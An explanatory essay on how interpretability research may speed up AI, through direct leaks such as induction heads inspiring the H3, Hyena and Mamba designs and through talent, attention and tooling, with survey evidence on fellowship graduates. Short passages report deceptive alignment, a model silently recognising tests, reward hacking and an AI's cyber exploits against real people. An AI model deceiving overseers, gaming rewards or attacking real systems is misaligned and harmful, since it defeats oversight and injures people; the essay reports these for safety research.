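# Indirect spillover from interpretability research: talent, attention and shared tools

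## Interpretability research and the worry that it speeds up AI

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the computation inside a neural network to try to explain the network's behaviour. Its roots go back at least to the 1980s, but it became prominent only after about 2020. Many of its researchers took it up because they fear that advanced AI could become dangerous, and some of them also worry that interpretability may help companies build stronger AI sooner. It may do so even if none of its findings helps an engineer, because the field also trains people, attracts attention and produces free software.

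### Reading a network's numbers

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. A language model such as Claude or Gemini turns a user's words into lists of numbers, passes those lists through many layers of multiplication and addition, and turns the result back into words. The multipliers are the network's *weights*, also called parameters. Training adjusts them gradually over a huge amount of text, and afterwards they stay fixed whatever the user types. The intermediate results are the *activations*, which change with every input. For example, the word "bank" produces different activations in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans.

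Anyone who holds the model's files can read all of these numbers exactly, but their meaning is not obvious because nobody wrote them. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers in *mechanistic* interpretability, the most ambitious branch, try to recover the algorithm that the weights carry out. Others try only to find out what information the activations contain.

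The simplest tool for that more modest job is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one chosen thing. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an essay for lay readers on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of an imaginary network with only three neurons. A researcher gives it many texts about cats, averages the activations and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35). That list defines a direction. To give a new text a cat score, the researcher multiplies its activations by the direction, entry by entry, and adds up the results. Activations of (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) score 0.56 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.70, while activations of (0.1, 0.9, 0) score 0.08. A threshold between the two gives a crude cat detector. Real models have thousands of activations for each word, and researchers usually fit the direction to labelled examples instead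 of taking an average, but the principle is the same.

A probe finds only what its maker thought to look for. Researchers who want an inventory of a model's concepts face a harder problem, since the early hope of finding one neuron for each concept failed. Networks seem to use combinations. In the same essay's illustration, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes a list of activations *x*, rewrites it as a much longer list *f* in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds an approximation *x̂* of the original from *f*. In its basic form, training minimises

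|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ Σ|*f*ᵢ|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Because the autoencoder can use only a few active entries for any one text, each entry tends to represent a recurring ingredient, which researchers call a feature. They name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* gives "Screwdrivers" and "Paris" as examples of such concepts. An early success was a feature for "God", found in a toy network of 512 neurons.

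Some of these results looked weaker on closer inspection. The "God" feature might fire on any passage with a vague tone of awe, or on text with no visible connection to religion, and different teams mapping the same model produced different maps. In practical uses such as lie detection, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

### Why people worried about AI want this work

Developers mostly judge a model by giving it tasks, including traps, and observing its behaviour. But a model could behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested. Barez and colleagues argue that the standard behavioural safeguards, such as training on human feedback, do not protect against deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others.

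There is some evidence of a gap between a model's output and its internal state. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for turning activations into sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone, and training rewards the pair for accuracy. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions suggested in 16% of cases that Claude was aware of being tested, though Claude never said so. In ordinary use the figure was below 1%. The descriptions sometimes include invented details, so Anthropic reads them for broad themes and looks for confirmation elsewhere. The figures are therefore suggestive and hardly measure what a model "knows", but researchers could not have obtained this evidence from the transcripts alone.

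Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has expressed the hope that researchers might understand the inner workings of AI systems before those systems reach an overwhelming level of power. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay from October 2026, describes how success would let developers turn down the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deceit, and supervise the model in use with something close to a perfect brain scan. The essay also says that the field is very far from this.

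### Where the field stands at the end of 2026

Probes are the main interpretability tool to have reached commercial products so far. Google runs them on versions of Gemini that the public uses, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are cheap to run because they reuse activations that Gemini computes anyway, whereas screening every request with a second language model may double the bill. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that their best probes roughly matched a screening model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using a language model to check the roughly 8% of requests where the probe was unsure cut errors further, though with wide error bars. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team redesigned them, and attackers who adapt to the defence still get through. Goodfire's *Models know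 when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that the start-up has built probes to detect an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model cheats on a task to collect the reward for completing it.

The large laboratories have meanwhile moved away from trying to understand a network completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) that it was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic on December 3, 2026. Anthropic's team had mainly worked on breaking models down into interpretable components and explaining how the components work together. It has shifted its priorities towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

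Lindsey gives reasons based on how the models behave. Newer models do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems silently, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude and other systems have also misbehaved in ways that call for investigation, including cyber exploits against real people and systems, and investigators want to know what the model was computing when it acted.

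The ambitious programme still has defenders. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated, from a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, that about nine in ten of the neuron signals examined have one main function. That would make networks far easier to understand than most of the field had believed. *I Can See Everything*, a newsletter post collecting reactions, describes the work as important and some of the excitement as overdone. It cites one observer who said that the loudest praise came from OpenAI staff outside interpretability, while interpretability researchers called the result fine.

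### The premise behind the worry

Amodei hopes that people will understand AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful, so anything that makes them powerful sooner leaves less time to understand them. *Capabilities research* is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply, such as designing a more efficient architecture. *Safety research* is work whose main aim is to make the systems less dangerous. People who consider faster capabilities progress harmful usually worry that safety will fall behind. Safeguards take time to build and test, so a stronger model that arrives early will have weaker ones.

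Some people who stand to lose a great deal from delay now act on this premise. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks in late 2026 and moved more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens of technical staff it had already transferred. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

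Others reject the premise that speeding up AI is bad. The newsletter *AI #176 Part 2* quotes Sriram Krishnan, who warned as he left his post as a White House AI adviser in July 2026 that holding back the most advanced tools for even several weeks would probably be bad for American innovation. On Krishnan's view, an interpretability course whose graduates go on to build better models benefits the country. Both camps face the same causal question of how much interpretability speeds up AI, but they disagree on whether the speedup is a harm or a benefit.

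### Spillover, and how to count it

Research has *spillover* when it affects capabilities progress in ways the researchers did not intend. The obvious kind is a *direct technical leak*, in which someone uses an interpretability finding or method to build a more capable or cheaper system, and a few cases are on record. The distinction between intended and unintended effects is not always clear, because *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists better training and inference among the field's uses.

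*Indirect spillover* would occur through three channels even if no finding helped anyone build models. In the *talent channel*, people enter AI through interpretability and later do capabilities research. In the *attention channel*, interpretability research brings publicity and prestige, which attract investment. In the *tooling channel*, people use its open software and released model components for other purposes.

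The visible movement of talent, attention and tools from interpretability into capabilities work overstates how much interpretability research speeds up AI. For example, a physics student might take an interpretability course, spend two years on interpretability research and then join a pretraining team, which runs the first and largest stage of a new model's training. If she stays for five years, this looks like a clear case of spillover, because interpretability brought her into AI and a capabilities team got five years of her work.

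But if she would have gone into machine learning anyway and joined the same team straight after her degree, the course took two years of work away from capabilities research, because she spent them studying networks instead of building them. That loss is *diversion*, the opposite of spillover. If she would have stayed in physics without the course, all five of her years on the pretraining team are due to interpretability.

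The *counterfactual share* is the part of an effect that would not have happened without interpretability research. It is either all or none of the student's five years, but for a group of graduates it lies in between. If ten former students work on pretraining and seven would have done so anyway, the share is three in ten.

With these invented numbers the whole balance fits on one line. Let *q* be the probability that she would have gone into pretraining anyway, and assume that she would then have spent all seven years there. The expected change in capabilities work, in years, is

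5(1 − *q*) − 2*q* = 5 − 7*q*

which is zero when *q* is 5/7, or about 71%. Above that figure the course has, on average, slowed capabilities research down. The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the pretraining team would have filled her seat with someone nearly as good, the five years shrink towards nothing, and so do the two. If she would have drifted into machine learning only after several more years of physics, some of the five years count after all. The sum also leaves out whatever good her interpretability research did.

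The subject is hard to settle mainly because nobody observes *q* directly. A career history shows where a person went, but not where they would have gone otherwise. Money and software raise the same difficulty. An investor may read about interpretability and then buy into an AI company they already planned to invest in, and an engineer who downloads a free library might have written a substitute in a week.

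In a public debate in April 2023, researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, asked whether findings in mechanistic interpretability could increase capabilities faster than they advance alignment. Most of the discussion concerned technical findings. Participants also raised general excitement about AI as a smaller risk, though they noted that it might draw some researchers out of capabilities work. Their advice ranged from publishing almost everything to keeping results within a closed community. Several participants thought that interpretability had done little for capabilities so far mainly because it did not yet work very well, and that its value for safety and its value for capabilities would probably rise together. Interpretability works better now. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers used activation-reading tools to find the training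 data that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answer English questions in other languages, a repair that would be useful to any product team.

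## Direct technical leaks and where indirect spillover begins

Participants in the April 2023 debate described three ways interpretability can directly help people who build stronger models. In the most literal case, an insight raises capability by itself, for instance when someone redesigns a network to make it easier to understand and it also performs better. Participants knew of no such case, although one redesign had made a model somewhat easier to read with almost no loss of performance. A finding can also motivate capabilities work, because an engineer who reads how a model does something may think of a better design. Finally, interpretability tools can speed up the cycle of changing and testing a model. A team that can check directly whether a model has learned a concept may need fewer rounds of retraining.

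Indirect spillover would remain even if every finding and method in interpretability were useless to engineers, whereas these direct leaks would not. The physics student who moves from interpretability to a pretraining team would still make that move, provided the team hired her because she could train networks. But if engineers model a new kind of layer on a mechanism that interpretability researchers discovered, the layer is a direct leak because it depends on that discovery.

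### What an induction head does

The best-documented leak began with a discovery about *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through layers that contain *attention heads*, the components that move information from one place in the text to another. For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. The better an earlier token's key matches the current token's query, the more of the earlier token's value the head adds to its output.

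*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a pair of attention heads that together continue a repeated pattern. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A head in an early layer copies into each token some information about the token before it, so "sat" carries information about "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", a head in a later layer, called the *induction head*, uses that information to find "sat" and makes it more likely as the next word. The same rule works on pairs of tokens that did not appear together in training, so the model has not just memorised common phrases.

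Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by giving models a sequence of random tokens and then repeating it. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (*prefix matching*) and raises that token's probability (*copying*).

Olsson and colleagues cared about induction heads because of *in-context learning*, a language model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes next. They measured it by comparing a model's prediction error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. Across 34 transformers, most of this ability appeared during a short phase early in training, just when the induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the jump in ability shifted to that time too. Removing the heads from small trained models greatly reduced in-context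 learning. For large models the evidence was only correlational, and the researchers called their overall case circumstantial. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) still describes the mechanism as particularly important, and presents a theory that predicts how long it takes to form in a simplified transformer.

The researchers worked at Anthropic and presented the study as a step towards making AI safer. Nothing in it proposes a better model.

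### From the discovery to H3 and Hyena

Attention is expensive on long texts. Each token needs a comparison with every earlier one, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. Several groups were looking for a cheaper replacement, and one candidate was the *state space model*, which goes through the text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size:

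*x*ᵢ = **A***x*ᵢ₋₁ + **B***u*ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = **C***x*ᵢ + **D***u*ᵢ

Here *u*ᵢ is the input at step *i*, *x*ᵢ is the summary, *y*ᵢ is the output, and training sets the matrices **A** to **D**. The computation required grows nearly in proportion to the length of the text. But these models were clearly worse at language than transformers.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two toy tasks to look for the reason. In the induction head task, a model receives 30 symbols, including a special marker that appears once in the middle and again at the end. It must output the symbol that followed the marker the first time. In associative recall, it receives a list of pairs such as *a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1*, followed by *a*, and must answer *2*. Fu and colleagues chose these tasks because Olsson and colleagues had argued that the ability to solve them, or variants of them, accounts for most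 in-context learning.

They tested small two-layer models on the toy tasks and then trained larger ones, with about 125 million parameters, on web text. The text results are in perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better).

| Type of layer | Induction head task (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
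| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 (the new design) | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention (transformer) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

From the failures of the older models, Fu and colleagues concluded that they lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular token, and comparing tokens that are far apart. H3 supplies both. Its core is

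**Q** ⊙ SSM_diag( SSM_shift(**K**) ⊙ **V** )

where **Q**, **K** and **V** are three versions of the input, much like the queries, keys and values of attention, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Take the pair *a 3*. The "shift" component delays the input by a step, so when *3* arrives the layer still holds *a*. The inner multiplication lets *3* through because *a* came just before it, and the "diagonal" component stores *3* for the rest of the text. When *a* comes up again, the outer multiplication releases the stored *3*. This is close to the pair of heads that Olsson and colleagues described, rebuilt from cheaper parts. The shift does the job of the early head, which tells each token what preceded it.

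A few months later, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) set out in *Hyena Hierarchy* to remove attention altogether. They chose between designs using an expanded set of recall and induction tasks, which they described as grounded in mechanistic interpretability. Each test took at most a few minutes on common hardware, and the scores correlated to some extent with performance in real pretraining, so the team could discard weak designs early. The resulting layer, Hyena, alternates long filters with multiplications that depend on the input. A Hyena model with 335 million parameters matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less computation, and on sequences of 64,000 tokens the layer ran 100 times faster than highly optimised attention.

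In a post about the project, Poli and colleagues wrote that it "would not have been possible without" several lines of earlier research, including mechanistic work on transformers. People who use a leak rarely describe it so openly.

It is harder to say how much H3 depended on the discovery of induction heads. Fu and colleagues credit associative recall to a different source. They took the multiplications from linear attention, a form of attention from 2020 that requires less computation. H3's speed also depended on a separate algorithm for using graphics chips efficiently, which has no evident connection with induction heads. The design required only that recall matter for ordinary text, which Fu and colleagues checked themselves. It did not depend on the bold hypothesis that induction heads explain most in-context learning in large models.

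Their results give another reason for caution. They also trained hybrids in which two of the twelve layers kept ordinary attention. The H3 hybrid reached a perplexity of 19.6, better than the full transformer. But a hybrid of the older Gated State Spaces layers reached 19.8, even though those layers had barely beaten guessing on the induction head task. With two layers of attention, H3's advantage over the older design fell from 3.0 points to 0.2. The large models that later adopted layers requiring less compute than attention mostly kept some attention too.

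### What became of the designs by 2026

Neither H3 nor Hyena became the standard layer of a leading language model. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) explains why designs that combine filters with multiplications learn associative recall less efficiently than attention does. These designs have difficulty selecting what to carry forward, which depends on what the text contains.

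Mamba, a state space model from December 2023, addressed this by letting the input change how the running summary updates. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) motivated this change with two toy tasks, including the induction heads task, for which they cited Olsson and colleagues. They also built Mamba's basic block by merging the H3 block with a standard transformer component. Tri Dao had worked on both H3 and Hyena. Mamba solved the induction task on sequences of more than a million tokens, and its 3-billion-parameter version matched transformers twice its size.

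Several large models use designs descended from Mamba. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), Nemotron-H combines ordinary attention with Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, and Qwen3.5 uses three Gated DeltaNet layers for every layer of full attention. The paper that introduced Gated DeltaNet, cited in *Dual DeltaNet* (2026), is subtitled "Improving Mamba2 with delta rule". *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that Kimi Delta Attention refines Gated DeltaNet by letting different parts of the memory fade at different rates. Kimi Delta Attention is a main component of Kimi K3, which Kimi (2026) introduced as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The next version, K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, still uses Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its 93 layers, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

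So it is possible to draw a line from a safety-motivated study in 2022 to one of the strongest open models of 2026. The line is thin, though. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the layer a different ancestry, which starts with linear attention and runs through DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet. DeltaNet keeps a memory matrix *S* and updates it at each token with

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + βₜ(*v*ₜ − *S*ₜ₋₁*k*ₜ)*k*ₜᵀ

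where *S*ₜ₋₁*k*ₜ is the value that the memory currently returns for the key *k*ₜ, and *v*ₜ is the value it should return. The bracket is the error, and βₜ sets how much of it to correct. If the memory already gives the right answer, nothing changes. This is plainly a device for associative recall, but researchers were treating linear attention as this kind of memory by 2021, before the induction heads study appeared. The gate that Gated DeltaNet adds, which lets old memories fade, comes in SemiAnalysis's account from the LSTM, a much older recurrent network. Kimi K3 might therefore look much the same if nobody had discovered induction heads.

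The recall tests have influenced later work more clearly than the designs have. *Kaczmarz Linear Attention* (2026) evaluates a new layer on a version of associative recall with several queries. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) compares four such layers, including Kimi Delta Attention, with ordinary attention and identifies retrieval by prefix matching as a particular weakness. Prefix matching is half of Olsson and colleagues' 2022 definition of an induction head. This weakness helps explain why developers still build hybrids, which *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes as the usual form in frontier models.

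*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, an early forum post about H3 and Hyena, predicted that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. One commenter added that no capability gain credited to interpretability had yet lasted as models grew. Both were right about H3 and Hyena. But the forecast was wrong if "this type of architecture" means replacing most attention with computationally efficient recurrent layers, as Kimi K3 does.

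### Other candidates, and what counts as interpretability

The *logit lens* resembles an engineering technique called *early exit*, but early exit came first. A language model normally converts the activations of its last layer into a prediction of the next token. The logit lens, which *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context* (2024) credits to the blogger Nostalgebraist in 2020, applies the same conversion to an earlier layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. Early exit uses nearly the same operation to save money. If a model with 40 layers already gives a confident prediction at layer 20, it can stop and skip the remaining layers. Engineers had proposed networks with early exits by 2016, four years before the logit lens, so the lens may have encouraged later versions but cannot have been the origin of the idea. A resemblance between two techniques is weak evidence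 of a leak unless the dates fit and somebody credits the earlier work.

Christopher Potts of Stanford gives a longer list in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He credits interpretability with H3 and the similar model BASED, and with a leading image classifier that Zeiler and Fergus found in 2013 by using a new method to see which parts of an image mattered to a network. The list also includes better ways of encoding word order, the many improvements that followed from close study of attention, and "register" tokens, which are blank extra inputs that improved image models after researchers noticed where those models were storing information. Potts was answering the charge that interpretability never improves anything, so a generous count helped his case. He included informal analysis that relies on intuition and trial and error.

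A count that broad includes much of ordinary machine learning research, since people who improve models usually look at what is going wrong first. If interpretability means explaining a network's behaviour by studying its internal computation, register tokens and the 2013 classifier both qualify, and the classifier is a good early example of a tool speeding up capabilities work. *Scaling laws*, which sometimes appear in lists of this kind, do not qualify. They are formulas that predict a model's error from its size, training data and amount of computation, and researchers can obtain them without looking inside a network, by training many models and fitting a curve to the results. Scaling laws have guided how companies spend their training budgets, so anyone who credits them to interpretability will conclude that the field has sped up AI a great deal.

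More recent candidates are modest. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) is another case of a discovery motivating a design. It presents a variant of attention that can form induction heads with fewer and narrower layers, and offers it as a better way to model language. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) uses interpretability methods to compare architectures. The researchers corrupted part of the input, then restored individual internal signals to see which ones brought back the right answer. They found that attention and BASED solve associative recall by induction, while Mamba retrieves the answer directly, and that Mamba and BASED both need short convolutions, small filters that mix neighbouring tokens. Kimi K3's main layer also contains short convolutions, but H3 already had one in 2022, so the study explained a component that engineers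 were using anyway.

The clearest case of a direct technical leak from 2026 is Anthropic's use of interpretability to trace a language fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which led to a repair but no new ability. Such uses are probably more common than public examples suggest, because a company that improves a model this way has little reason to announce it.

### What citations and surveys show

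Individual cases cannot show how common this kind of influence is. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tried to measure it across natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies language software. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, made up of every paper published at two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, plus the papers these cite and those that cite them. They also annotated the themes of 556 papers from the graph and surveyed 138 people in the field, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

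Much of the survey suggests that the subfield has a real influence. Among respondents outside it, 60% said it gives them research ideas, and 65% said it changes how they think about what models can and cannot do. Only nine of the 138 reported no effect on their work. When Mosbach and colleagues asked whether progress between 2019 and 2024 would have been slower without the subfield's findings, most respondents agreed, but most also disagreed that it would have been impossible. People who worked in the subfield, or read a lot of its research, credited it with less influence on progress than outsiders did. They may know the subfield better, or they may have been thinking of its average paper while outsiders thought of the famous ones.

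Of the five areas in the survey, respondents thought interpretability mattered least for engineering large language models, the area most relevant to whether it speeds up capabilities. The most common answer there, at 47%, was "somewhat important", while 31% called it unimportant. For research on bias, 72% called it very important.

The citation evidence is also mixed. Mosbach and colleagues looked at 456 outside papers that drew heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability and analysis papers, and found that over a third proposed new methods. This is good evidence that interpretability research influences outside work, but it doesn't show how often, because they selected the papers for being heavily influenced. They also examined the 50 most-cited papers from outside the subfield and found that 22 were strongly influenced by interpretability work. They conclude that the most influential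 outside work cites interpretability without being driven by it. That may well be right, but 22 out of 50 is a sizeable minority, and they identified strong influence using the "highly influential" label from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar rather than by asking the researchers.

The design of Mosbach and colleagues' study limits its evidence about leaks. They counted any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how models behave or work, including studies of bias and robustness that never examine a model's weights. They also acknowledge that they may have missed influential research that appeared on forums or company websites. Anthropic, for example, published the induction heads study on the web. In the survey, 41% of respondents were PhD students and only one respondent was an industry practitioner who did not do research, so the answers about engineering mostly reflect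 the views of academic researchers.

Even perfect citation data would leave the main question open. Researchers cite earlier work for many reasons, including courtesy, and in this study they cited influential interpretability papers most often as background. A citation can show that Fu and colleagues knew about induction heads, but not whether they would have chosen the same recall tests anyway. Engineers who use a finding inside a company may never publish, so they leave no citation. A student who enters AI because of an interpretability paper and then joins a pretraining team may never cite that paper, yet may matter more to indirect spillover than many citations.

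### Where the boundary is hard to draw

An engineer might learn how transformers work from well-written interpretability essays. If she later designs a layer around induction heads because she read about them, the leak is direct, even though she came across the idea while studying. If the essays mainly taught her the standard workings of attention, which a textbook would also have covered, she would still have made her improvement if every interpretability finding were useless, so it belongs to the talent channel.

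Some of what she learned will fall between these cases. Mosbach and colleagues mention the "residual stream", a widely used picture of a transformer in which every layer reads from and writes to one shared channel. It is partly a teaching device and partly a claim about how transformers compute. A workable rule is to call the effect direct only when someone can point to a design decision that the idea changed. The rule will miss some direct leaks, because people forget where their ideas came from.

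A researcher who leaves interpretability for a pretraining team can cause both indirect spillover and a direct leak. Her experience of running experiments on large clusters has an indirect effect, because it would be just as useful if she had gained it in another branch of machine learning. If she also knows how to trace a model's fault to particular training data by reading its activations, and her new team uses that method, that is a direct leak. An estimate that puts all her output under the talent channel and then adds the value of the methods she brought counts part of her work twice.

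The use of interpretability tools in capabilities work is closest to the tooling channel, because the same software can serve both. An engineer might install a library that records a model's activations to find out why the model makes mistakes in arithmetic. This is a direct leak, because she is relying on an interpretability method to reveal something true about the network. Her colleague might install the same library only because it is a convenient way to load many different models, and he would benefit just as much if interpretability had never explained anything. His use belongs to the tooling channel, though download counts don't distinguish it from hers.

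## Researchers who enter through interpretability and where they go

Spillover through talent is easier to trace than spillover through shared software, because the programmes that train safety researchers survey their graduates. The argument that this talent spillover speeds up AI has four premises: interpretability brings people into the field, some of them end up in capabilities work, they would not have done that work otherwise, and their work makes a difference to the pace of progress. The surveys give reasonable evidence about where people go, but little about where they would have gone otherwise, and they rarely separate interpretability from the rest of AI safety.

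### What newcomers learn and why a capabilities team would want it

Interpretability is an easy field to try. Ryan Kidd runs MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers. In a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he pointed out that plenty of excellent interpretability research uses models well behind the frontier. A student can download a small open model and look for induction heads at home, learning to load a model, run it on test inputs and read its activations. No company would pay much for those skills, but they may help her get onto a course.

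ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a five-week course in London. In 2026 it received 571 applications, and 26 people finished. The first week is optional and covers the basics of neural networks. The next three weeks cover, in turn, transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it), and testing language models. The last week is for projects. At the start and end of the course, ARENA asked participants to rate their confidence in various skills out of 10.

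| Skill | Before | After | Use in capabilities work |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks | 4.3 | 7.0 | Most model development |
| Building a one-layer transformer from scratch | 6.6 | 9.2 | Changing a model's architecture |
| Finding the circuit behind a behaviour | 4.3 | 7.9 | Diagnosing faults |
| Building an agent with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm | 2.9 | 7.6 | Training models by reward |
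| Applying PPO to human feedback | 4.6 | 8.5 | Turning a raw language model into an assistant |
| Designing and building a language-model agent | 4.5 | 8.3 | Products that carry out tasks |

People who have just enjoyed a course may overrate what they learned, so the size of the gains is doubtful. But only one of the six skills is specific to interpretability. ARENA says that it selects people who are likely to pursue safety instead of general AI development, "despite teaching skills applicable to both". According to ARENA, a 2023 version of the course also covered training at scale, which is close to the daily work of a pretraining team.

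ARENA's curriculum drew on a machine-learning bootcamp from Redwood Research, a safety non-profit in Berkeley. In the winter of 2022–23, Redwood also ran REMIX, which put newcomers straight onto interpretability research with language models. A programme like REMIX covers less of machine learning than ARENA does, but gives more practice in running experiments and working out why they failed, skills that capabilities teams also need.

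ARENA's participants estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average. On that estimate, the course saves about a month, which would hardly change anyone's career. One participant, however, said the main benefit was the structure and motivation for the learning to happen at all. Without the course, someone like that might never have acquired the skills.

The next stage is usually a mentored fellowship, such as MATS. It lasts 12 weeks, and roughly three quarters of fellows stay for a further 6 to 12 months. According to the MATS call for applications, each fellow works on a research project under an experienced researcher and has a computing budget of $12,000. Fellows learn to choose a question, design an experiment, get it working and write it up. In the programme's 2025 alumni survey, 32 people said MATS had improved their research or technical skills,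 30 said it had strengthened their CV, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor.

The stronger CV is partly a result of selection. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer 2026 cohort. For its track in empirical research, MATS ranked applicants by a composite score:

score = 0.50*R* + 0.35*T* + 0.15*S*

*T* = 0.50*M* + 0.30*E* + 0.20*A*

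Here *R* stands for research skills, *T* for technical execution and *S* for soft skills. Technical execution combines machine-learning engineering (*M*), software engineering (*E*) and mathematics (*A*). MATS adjusts *R* for how closely the applicant's experience fits the research on offer. The formula has no term for motivation, although MATS asks about it on the application form. A pretraining team could use nearly the same formula, and anyone who hires a MATS fellow benefits from the screening without paying for it.

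People disagree about how much this shapes the kind of researcher who comes out. In the comments under Kidd's essay *AI safety undervalues founders*, a critic argued that mentors increasingly want plain machine-learning skill, and that MATS had found a way to connect people with machine-learning jobs. The critic also thought that half of recent participants could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd rejected the last claim but agreed that more and more mentors care mainly about research ability, which he considered a good thing. Neither offered a measurement of participants' commitment to safety. If the critic is right, recent fellows may move into capabilities work more readily than the early fellows, whose careers supply most of the long-run evidence.

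### Where graduates go

ARENA publishes participants' outcomes only as of the end of each course. In 2024, ARENA reported that 4 of 33 participants had full-time safety roles and 24 were applying for such roles or planning to. In 2025, it reported that 8 of 28 had offers of full-time safety work, most of which they held before arriving, and 19 more were applying or planning to. In 2026, 6 of the 26 participants had jobs, all arranged before the course, and 6 were in the middle of a hiring process, two of them because of the course. Another 13 were applying or planning to apply, and one intended to work in a neighbouring field.

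The participants wanted to work in safety when they left. But somebody who leaves ARENA in June hoping for a safety job may accept a job training models in December, and these reports would still count her as a success.

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on making AI systems safe, and another 29% were doing such research independently. Only one person (1.4%) chose "working/interning on AI capabilities".

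Two more alumni who chose that answer replied too late for the statistics. MATS published descriptions of all three jobs. One was at a start-up incubator and involved companies that the respondent thought would improve safety. The other two were at Anthropic, one on the pretraining team and one combining pretraining with alignment. Both people moved from a safety fellowship into pretraining, but MATS did not give their fellowship topics, so it is unclear whether they entered through interpretability. A rate based on one, two or three people is also unreliable when more than half of the alumni did not reply, and anyone who had left safety research had less reason to answer a questionnaire from a safety organisation.

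The figure MATS quotes most often is that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. In one call for applications, MATS gives this figure beside its total of 446 fellows, but in another it specifies that the 80% refers to alumni who graduated before 2025, so the percentage may not apply to the whole total. Some of the remaining 20% will be studying or doing unrelated jobs rather than working in capabilities research.

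Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is a rough outside check based on the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including 218 from MATS. It also found that about 80% worked in AI safety. When a reader asked about capabilities work, Clay estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, were at frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable models) outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. Some of these people may work in policy or law rather than on capabilities. The share among technical fellows could be higher, though, because the nine programmes include several for governance and one for journalism, whose graduates seldom train models. Clay classified people quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, and called the results directional.

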